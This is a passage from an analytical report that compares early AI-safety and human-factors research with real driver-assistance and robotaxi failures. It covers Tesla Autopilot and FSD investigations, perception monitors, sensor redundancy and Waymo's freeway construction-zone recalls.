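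Salay and colleagues were the exception. They described hazards that ISO 26262's definition leaves out, including an operator who becomes complacent because the assistance seems smarter than it is, such as a driver who stops monitoring an automated steering function. They added that automation can erode the skills a driver needs to step in, even without a malfunction or misuse. The discussion is only one paragraph in a paper about something else, and it draws on human-factors research, but it is quite specific.

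### Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach

Casner, Hutchins and Norman published their paper in May 2016. On 7 May, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove under a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, killing the car's driver. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It named the main causes as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that the system's design contributed by permitting "prolonged disengagement" from driving.

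In its 2017 report on this crash, the NTSB explained that Tesla's safeguard had not worked because Autopilot inferred attention from the force a driver applied to the steering wheel. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere, and an attentive driver may apply too little force to register. The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find a better way to sense driver engagement and to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five responded, but Tesla had not by early 2020.

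On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its highway lane and into the area that divides the road from an exit, where it hit a barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, did nothing to stop it. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too heavily on Autopilot, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had made both easier.

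On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 travelling at about 69 mph drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver, who had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds earlier. The NTSB again found inattention due to overreliance, but a vigilance decrement cannot develop in ten seconds. If the finding is correct, the driver must have come to over-rely on Autopilot during earlier trips. The NTSB also blamed Tesla for letting drivers use the system on roads with cross traffic, which it was not designed for, and NHTSA for having no method of checking carmakers' safeguards.

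### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. It closed the case on 25 April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

NHTSA set aside 489 of these crashes for reasons including insufficient data, fault by another vehicle, and evidence that Autopilot had been off, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The remaining 467 fell into three groups, which also appear among the first 20 crashes that NHTSA identified in cars with Tesla's later fix.

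| Type of crash | Before the recall | After the fix, as of April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver cancelled the steering function, apparently without realising | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. Of the full set of 956 crashes, 29 were fatal, but NHTSA had excluded many of these as unrelated, indeterminate or another driver's fault, so they cannot all be attributed to inattentive Autopilot users.

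NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) contains the best evidence on how these crashes happen. For 109 frontal collisions, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least 5 seconds in 59 cases, including 19 of 10 seconds or more, and under 2 seconds in only 8. In a separate set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all.

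The braking figure does not measure what share of Autopilot users stop watching. Drivers who braked early mostly avoided a crash, so crash data leaves them out and overrepresents drivers who reacted late. The visibility figures are more useful because they show that many of the drivers who crashed had enough time to react. NHTSA also found that drivers had crashed while satisfying Tesla's own checks on their engagement.

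Comparison with other Level 2 systems suggested that Autopilot's design contributed to the problem. When a driver steered a little by hand, the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane-centring and then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on what the system would do. It also thought the name "Autopilot" made drivers more likely to trust the system too much.

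### A recall that may not have worked

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. In the recall report, it acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla maintained that the driver was responsible for the car at all times, and Electrek (2024) reported that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings.

The fix was a software update in five parts, listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

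- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, after which cancelling the steering also cancels the cruise control;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in some models.

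NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, on the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites the 20 new crashes, its preliminary tests, and the fact that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy. That part, the single-pull option, was meant to stop drivers from believing the car was still steering when it was not. NHTSA found that a driver could turn the option off again while driving. With the cabin camera covered, its testers could not detect any difference in when the old and new software began their warnings.

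The three types of crash occurred in almost the same proportions before and after the fix. Frontal collisions, for example, made up 45 per cent of both sets. Nothing in the twenty crashes suggests that the update removed any of the three problems, but the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. Without mileage data, it also cannot show whether crashes became rarer.

Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the recalled vehicles, nearly 99 per cent, by the January 2026 filing in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But the recall query was still open in late May 2026, more than two years after it began, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA then had three other active investigations into Tesla's driver assistance, including one on poor visibility.

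### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* on the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died beside the Tahoe, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

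In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash tied to Autopilot. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. CBT News described the verdict as the first by a federal jury over such a crash.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. Its point about causation was serious, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. The jury evidently thought both he and Tesla had contributed. A verdict like this assigns liability based on the evidence the two sides chose to present, so it is weaker evidence of how a crash happened than an NTSB report.

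The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) noted in February. Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, 凤凰网科技 reported. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

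### Ford's BlueCruise and the Xiaomi SU7

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera checks where they are looking, which addresses the NTSB's main complaint about steering-wheel sensors. But in February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NHTSA opened an investigation that April and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 cars. The agency had found that the system's ability to detect stationary vehicles was limited in some conditions.

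Complacency explains the two crashes less well than it explains the Williston crash. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and alcohol impairs supervision with or without automation. Gaze cameras can miss inattention, since a person can look at the road without thinking about it.

A Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, China, on 29 March 2025, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on as it approached a section closed for roadworks. It issued an obstacle alert and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the alert. Xiaomi also recorded a hands-off warning about eight minutes earlier.

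The driver responded quickly to the alert, so the main problem may have been how little time was left. An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks before the car detected them, but Xiaomi's timeline does not show when they became visible.

China's industry ministry responded within three weeks. In April 2025 it summoned carmakers and told them not to exaggerate their systems' abilities in advertising or test unfinished features on customers. It also tightened control over software updates. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance that would require cars to monitor whether drivers had their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. The NTSB's 2017 request for better monitoring was only a recommendation.

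### Tesla's reply

Tesla's defence has two parts. The company says that it tells drivers to supervise, and it says that its cars crash less per mile.

Tesla warns on its website that its more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), requires active supervision. But a written warning does little about a lapse of attention that the driver does not notice, and Tesla's leaders have sent the opposite message. According to Carrier Management, Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company "almost" felt comfortable letting people text and drive.

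The crash figures are less convincing as a defence because they compare different kinds of crashes. In 2025 Tesla claimed that its cars were ten times safer with driver assistance on. It compared its own crashes in which an air bag deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often much milder. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using air-bag crashes on both sides, and the factor fell to about three. Tesla later dropped Autopilot from the calculation and claimed a factor of seven for FSD, but it still used the mismatched crash categories.

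The remaining factor of three also reflects the cars' age. Teslas average 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for American vehicles overall, and newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and similar features. Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it, whereas federal reporting uses 30 seconds. According to the letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), a dangerous manoeuvre may force a driver to take over moments before a collision. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would report it.

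Road type alone could make a driver-assistance system look much safer than it is. Suppose that every car, assisted or not, has 1 crash per million miles on highways and 3 per million in cities. If 90 per cent of the miles driven with the system are on highways, its rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 crashes per million miles. If 30 per cent of ordinary driving is on highways, the rate for ordinary driving is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. The system then looks twice as safe even though it has no effect. These numbers are invented, but according to Tesla's data people use FSD mostly on highways, and drivers tend to switch such systems off when a situation looks difficult.

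Differences between drivers could also distort the comparison. Teenagers crash far more often per mile than middle-aged people, and few of them drive new Teslas. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for road type and drivers' ages, and the apparent advantage disappeared. His adjustments relied on data from other sources, so they do not show that Autopilot was dangerous overall. Outside researchers can't do much better while Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

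Even a sound figure would not refute NHTSA's finding. If driver assistance prevented ten crashes and caused three that better monitoring would have prevented, it would be safer than no assistance but would still have a defect worth fixing.

### How the warnings score

| Work | Hazard match | Mechanism match | Frequency, date or place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) | Yes | Yes | None |
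| Salay and colleagues (2017) | Yes | Yes, briefly | None |
| Koopman and Wagner (2016) | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | None |
| Burton and colleagues (2017) | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | None |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | No | No | None |
| Varshney (2016) | No | No | None |
| Cheng and colleagues (2017–2019) | No | No | None |

The human-factors researchers clearly anticipated the mechanism of these failures. Their account predicts crashes in which a hazard was visible for several seconds and the driver did little. A record of unavoidable hazards would fit it poorly. Most of the frontal collisions that NHTSA could time fit the prediction. Bainbridge, and Parasuraman and Riley, had described the same mechanism in other industries decades earlier.

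The match does not extend to all 467 Autopilot crashes. The 111 cases of cancelled steering look more like mode confusion, where a person misjudges what the automation is doing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods had described this in airline cockpits in the 1990s, so human-factors research had covered it too, in a separate line of work. It is harder to say that any research anticipated the 145 losses of grip. NHTSA saw signs of driver disengagement in them too, but a car that slides on a wet road usually leaves its lane almost at once, and even an alert driver might not save it.

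The machine-learning agendas missed this failure because they treated the human as a source of labels, approvals or second opinions, and assumed that the quality of this input did not depend on how well the machine performed. Among the safety engineers, only Salay and colleagues used the older research in their work.

None of these authors estimated how often drivers would stop watching or how many people would die. Norman (2016) came closest to making a prediction that could be proved wrong. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, a note on his website about the joint paper, he said he had long regarded the mostly automated stage as the most dangerous part of the transition. Testing this claim would require crash rates for each level of automation on similar roads with similar drivers, and NHTSA does not collect the mileage data needed to calculate them.

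## Sensors and classifiers that fail without noticing

A driver who has stopped watching the road depends on the car to warn them when it cannot detect what is on the road. Several early research agendas gave reasons to expect learned systems to be bad at this, because a neural network can give a wrong answer with as much confidence as a right one.

### Training data as the specification

For a learned component, the training examples take the place of a written specification. Koopman and Wagner's example was a pedestrian detector trained on few or no wheelchair users. Developers can unintentionally produce a detector that misses wheelchair users by collecting images of streets where few of them pass, and reviewers have no written requirement to question.

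Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a gap in the collected data, because developers usually hold back part of that data as the test set, which then has the same gap. If one pedestrian in 10,000 in the collection uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user can still find 99.99 per cent of the pedestrians in the test set.

Amodei and colleagues described the problem more generally. When the data a model receives in use is distributed differently from its training data, they wanted the model to still perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly. As an example of failure at the second requirement, they described a speech recognition system that is trained on clean speech and does badly on noisy speech, yet often assigns high confidence to its mistakes.

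One standard correction is to weight each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), its probability in use divided by its probability in the training data. If fog makes up 1 per cent of the training images and 5 per cent of driving, each foggy image counts five times. If the training data contain no foggy images, the method can't correct for fog because it has no examples to weight. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in training and in use, which Amodei and colleagues considered a strong and untestable assumption.

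"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned that a safety check that relies on a trained model, such as a vision system used to judge whether a route is clear, can fail silently if its input differs too much from the model's training data.

### Getting a network to report doubt

A classifier's confidence score is a poor guide to whether it recognises an object, because the score only compares the classes it was trained on with one another. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a classifier trained only on cars, lorries and cyclists gives a strange object raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. The probability for "car" is *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰), or 99 per cent. The object looks much more like a car than like a lorry or a cyclist, but it may not look much like a car.

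McAllister and colleagues proposed Bayesian deep learning as a remedy. In one practical version, the software runs the same image through the network many times with different neurons randomly switched off, and measures uncertainty by how much the outputs disagree. Their paper separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. One of their examples was an over-exposed image, and a camera facing a low sun mainly has this kind of problem. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, as when a detector has never been trained on images of wheelchairs, and it shrinks as the model learns from more data of the right kind.

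McAllister and colleagues illustrated the benefit of passing on probabilities with a car approaching a junction where an oncoming vehicle is about to turn across its path. The perception software detects the vehicle but misses its flashing indicator. If it passes on only its best guess, the prediction software has no evidence of a turn. Passing on probabilities lets the planning software allow for a turn and avoid the crash. The researchers acknowledged that existing approximations can underestimate the model's uncertainty, which would still leave the planner overconfident.

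The fortiss researchers tried to check directly whether an input resembled the training data. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor they developed with the car-parts maker DENSO. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again and, for each image it classifies correctly, record which neurons in a layer near the output are on. This gives them a set of known patterns for each class. On the road, the monitor compares the pattern from each new image with the set for the predicted class and issues a warning if it finds nothing similar. In the paper's illustration, a network labels a scooter as a car, and the monitor warns that no car in the training data produced that pattern.

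Engineers have to choose how many neurons may differ before the monitor issues a warning. Cheng and colleagues tried several settings on a network that misreads 1.19 per cent of handwritten digits. The last column below follows from their other figures.

| Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
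| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

At its strictest setting, the monitor catches most of the errors, but nearly nine in ten of its warnings are false alarms. At its most lenient setting, it rarely gives a warning and misses about five errors in six. The results were better for stop signs, where the most lenient setting flagged 4.58 per cent of images and 54.54 per cent of those were errors. These percentages would fit a test of only 240 images, with 11 flagged and 6 of them wrong, so they are weak evidence. The team also tried the monitor on a system that picks out the car ahead on a motorway, but gave no error rates for that test.

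Such a monitor may not catch glare. If glare hides a car completely, the neurons that respond to cars may stay off, just as they do on an empty road, and the pattern will look familiar. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a later overview of these methods, acknowledged that they mostly give no warning about inputs that resemble the training data but that the network gets wrong. The methods also don't specify which layer to monitor.

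Another fortiss tool was meant to find gaps in the data before training. In its main example, Cheng and colleagues sorted images by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface, which gives 72 combinations. Six photographs of a motorway near Munich covered 8.3 per cent of them. Since the number of combinations grows very quickly as categories are added, the tool requires only that the data cover every pair of conditions, such as rain at night. The six photographs covered 32 of the 57 pairs. The tool then suggests which image to collect next. But it can count only the conditions that someone has listed, and the weather options in this example were cloudy, rainy and sunny. The list did not include fog, airborne dust or a low sun, the three conditions in the Tesla crashes described below.

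### When two sensors fail together

Engineers have long dealt with unreliable components by using more than one. If a camera and a second sensor each miss one object in 1,000, the chance that both miss the same object is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, but only if their failures are independent.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the objects a car meets are in glare or fog, and that each sensor misses 1 in 20 of those. To keep its overall miss rate at about 1 in 1,000, each sensor must miss about 1 in 2,000 of the others. The chance that both miss the same object is then 0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005², or about 25 in a million. That is 25 times the result of the first calculation, although each sensor's average miss rate is unchanged. Almost all of the joint failures occur in bad visibility.

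The choice of sensors matters more than their number. A second forward camera helps little when the sun is low, because the glare affects both cameras. Fog shortens the range of lidar as well as cameras. Radar works through fog and is unaffected by sunlight, but ordinary automotive radar has low resolution and has trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign.

The Tesla in the 2016 Williston crash had both a camera and radar. McAllister and colleagues blamed perception software that mistook the trailer's white side for bright sky. Elon Musk said at the time that the radar ignored anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to prevent false braking. The two sensors had different weaknesses, but a high white trailer on a sunny day exposed both.

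Musk later cited false braking as an argument against radar. In a Twitter post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. The argument has some merit, because a second sensor improves safety only if the software can tell which sensor is right when the two disagree. If either sensor can trigger braking, their false alarms add up, so two sensors that each produce one per 1,000 miles will make the car brake needlessly about twice in that distance. If the software brakes only when both sensors agree, false alarms become rare, but the car misses an object whenever either sensor does. If each sensor misses 1 object in 1,000, the car will miss about 2.

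Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes private messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek's editor, who had received the messages, disputed this. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

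### Tesla's low-visibility crashes

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. As part of the change, it developed a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The safety of FSD in poor visibility now depends heavily on this one check and on how quickly the driver responds to the warning.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million Teslas after receiving reports of four crashes in which a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The agency first described the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to the degradation detection system failing to recognise a degraded state and warn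 the driver.

One of the four crashes killed Johna Story, a 71-year-old pedestrian, on 28 November 2023. She had got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare, and a Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). Her family settled with Tesla in June 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the evidence of what the car's software detected will not come out at trial.

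Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA later opened an audit because it had found numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

By the time NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had linked nine crashes to the suspected defect, with one death and one injury. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD consistently either did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

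Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a camera technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. The technique would not help much with fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

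There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

On the same day, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 cars. In a second NHTSA notice with the same title, it extended its concern to the updated detection system as well as the original, and listed six more recent incidents that it planned to examine. The agency said its evidence raised concerns, but it did not conclude that there was a defect.

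NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, contains 24 requests, some of which concern the mechanism that the early agendas described. The agency asks how large the training, validation and test sets were for two versions of the detection system, which Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust each set contained. These questions presuppose that the check on the cameras is itself a trained model, the kind of check that Amodei and colleagues warned might fail silently.

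Other requests concern the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. NHTSA asked about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these updates made the system miss more real hazards. It also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert annoys fewer drivers, but the drivers in these crashes may not have known that the system was performing poorly. The agency also asked Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including a claim on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

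Another request is for Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024, which would give a crash rate for FSD overall but not for FSD in fog or glare.

The request that drew the most attention was for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek thought it almost certainly contained an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That guess is reasonable but based on the title. Even if it is correct, it would not show that radar could have prevented these nine crashes, since earlier Teslas with radar also hit stationary vehicles.

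Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the requests, including the one about the radar document, and the agency gave it until 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The extension did not cover the questions about training data.

### Robotaxis that misjudged objects

Waymo and Cruise used lidar and radar as well as cameras, so a blinded camera is less likely to explain their collisions. Both companies filed recalls after their cars hit things that an attentive human driver would normally avoid. Nobody was hurt in any of the collisions described here.

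On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph. According to Cruise, the car had first seen both sections of the bus and treated them as connected. When the rear section blocked its view of the front, the software kept predicting the motion of the bus from the front section, which it could no longer see. The rear section slowed, and the car braked too late. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles.

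Waymo's first recall, which covered 444 vehicles, followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup was partly in another lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions. The second collision is an example of dependent failure, since two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

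In May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb around it. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had underestimated the harm from hitting the pole and that its map did not mark the edge of the roadway there. The company raised the damage score that the software assigns to poles, corrected its maps and recalled 672 vehicles.

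In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their earlier software could let them collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. The company had identified 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024. The public account of the cause was brief and leaves at least two possibilities open. The sensors may return little information about something as thin as a chain across a driveway, but the car could also have detected the chain and misjudged whether it could pass.

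| Failure | Cause the company reported | Most likely type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Predicted the bus's motion from a section the car could no longer see | Design error in tracking |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Wrong prediction for a vehicle towed at an odd angle | Probably a learning failure |
| Waymo, utility pole | Damage score too low; road edge missing from the map | Design error |
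| Waymo, chains and gates | Little detail published | Unknown |

The last column is a judgement, because the companies did not say which components they had trained and which they had programmed by hand. The towed pickup is the closest to Koopman and Wagner's wheelchair example. Few vehicles travel backwards at an angle, so a model trained on ordinary traffic would have had few examples from which to learn how they move. The bus fits that explanation less well, because articulated buses are common in San Francisco and Cruise's cars had encountered many of them. That failure came from a particular assumption about what to do when one part of a vehicle hides another, and an engineer could have found it by asking about that situation during a design review.

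### How far the predictions came true

McAllister and colleagues have the strongest claim to having anticipated Tesla's low-visibility crashes. They named over-exposed images as a source of uncertainty and explained how a car gets into danger when its perception software passes on a guess without its uncertainty. If NHTSA's preliminary account holds up, this is a mechanism match for the crashes in glare. Amodei and colleagues predicted that learned safety checks would fail silently, which is a clear hazard match. It would become a mechanism match if the crash conditions turned out to be unlike those in the detection system's training data.

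Koopman and Wagner's explanation depends on the same evidence. If Tesla trained its detector on few examples of fog, glare and dust, the missing examples were a gap in the design, as Koopman and Wagner had warned. If it had plenty of examples, a better explanation might be the thresholds Tesla chose to reduce false alarms, or images that contained too little information. Until Tesla's figures become public, both papers must score "unknown" on the mechanism question.

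Some of the credit belongs to older engineering. Drivers already knew that glare from a low sun hides things, and a hand-written vision program would have had trouble with it too. The machine-learning researchers added the expectation that the system would carry on without detecting the problem.

The runtime monitor was a proposed remedy, so the record can't show whether it would have worked. Tesla's detection system had the same purpose and seems to have had the same trade-off as in the fortiss results, where fewer false alarms meant more missed errors.

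The robotaxi recalls give the early research agendas less support. One of the four probably involved a failure mechanism that Koopman and Wagner described, two look like ordinary design errors, and the last is unexplained. None of the collisions required tampering with the car's inputs, and none of the early papers estimated how often such failures would occur. Much of the early technical work concerned whether a network could correctly identify what was in an image, but in at least three of these four cases the car had detected the object, and the error was in predicting how the object would move or how much damage it would do.

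## Road closures, police signals and traffic rules the software did not follow

A car that correctly identifies every object around it must still know how to respond to each one. Traffic law supplies many of the rules, but a police officer can overrule a green light, and a road crew can close a lane overnight with a row of cones. Koopman and Wagner doubted that developers could ever finish writing down such exceptions, and they proposed a remedy. Waymo's 2026 freeway recalls are a good test of both the warning and the remedy.

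### Too many exceptions to write down

In an ordinary car, the driver deals with whatever the designers left out. Engineers who specify a cruise control system don't have to decide what it should do when an officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, because the driver will brake and switch it off. Koopman and Wagner pointed out that a driverless car's software has to handle such exceptions itself. Their examples included tornadoes, wrong-way drivers, stolen traffic signs, local driving customs and armadillos.

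Exceptions can also occur together. Suppose that only 20 conditions matter, such as rain, darkness or roadworks, and that each is either present or absent. That gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about 1.05 million. Testing each one for a minute would take about two years.

Koopman and Wagner's plan to widen the operational design domain in stages keeps this number down at first. If the first stage excludes 12 of the 20 conditions, only 2⁸ = 256 combinations remain, and the same test takes a little over four hours.

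The plan requires the car to detect when it is outside its domain. If it misses one of the 12 excluded conditions, it is driving in a combination that nobody has tested.

### Recognising the edge of the domain

A car can easily check limits on where, when and how fast it may drive, because it can compare its position with a map and knows the time and its own speed. Other limits require it to perceive the thing the developer excluded. If a developer keeps cars out of roadworks because the software handles roadworks badly, the software must still recognise them reliably, and cars that stay away from roadworks collect few examples to train it on.

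Recognising a condition is usually easier than driving in it. A car can detect snow, for example, without being able to steer on it. But the software must recognise common conditions extremely reliably. If a fleet passes 1,000 lane closures a night and recognises 99.9 per cent of them, one car a night, on average, will drive into a closed lane. Engineers can make the software more sensitive, but then cars will brake for stray cones on open freeways, where sudden braking is dangerous too.

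Maps help with a road closure only if someone has entered it in time. Officials can also send a vehicle out of its domain by giving it a lawful order. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV explained that police or the state's transportation department may need to direct heavy automated trucks off a freeway and onto an alternate route during an emergency. That route may include roads the manufacturer never approved for the truck.

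### Waymo's first year on freeways

Waymo expanded its operating domain in stages, much as Koopman and Wagner had advised. Employees, journalists and other guests rode in its cars on freeways for more than a year before the public could, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company also tested on closed courses and in simulation, where it varied the behaviour of other road users to produce more examples of crashes and system failures. In November 2025 it opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets.

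Semafor's *Waymo's self-driving cars to operate on highways for first time* (2025) described freeways as easier for AI than streets because they have clear signs and lanes, though crashes on them are more likely to be fatal. In eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human as backup.

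On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. This happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its fleet got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out" near where lanes were merging.

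Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described a defect in which the software may have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, a car might detect the cones and still enter the closed lane to get away from a vehicle crowding it. In the second, it might enter because it had not identified the lane as closed. As in the flooded-road recall, Waymo left the space for the cause blank.

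While it worked on a repair, Waymo restricted freeway driving, which NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records as a change in the scope of operations. The repair dealt with both possible sources of the defect. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned works and made its remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and the public service returned in Phoenix first, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

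### The California ban and the November recalls

Despite the repair, Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents that Rivers described. Three cars then entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, probably on 9 November. The recall documents list three further incidents on that date, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the date of the Burlingame incidents as 5 November.

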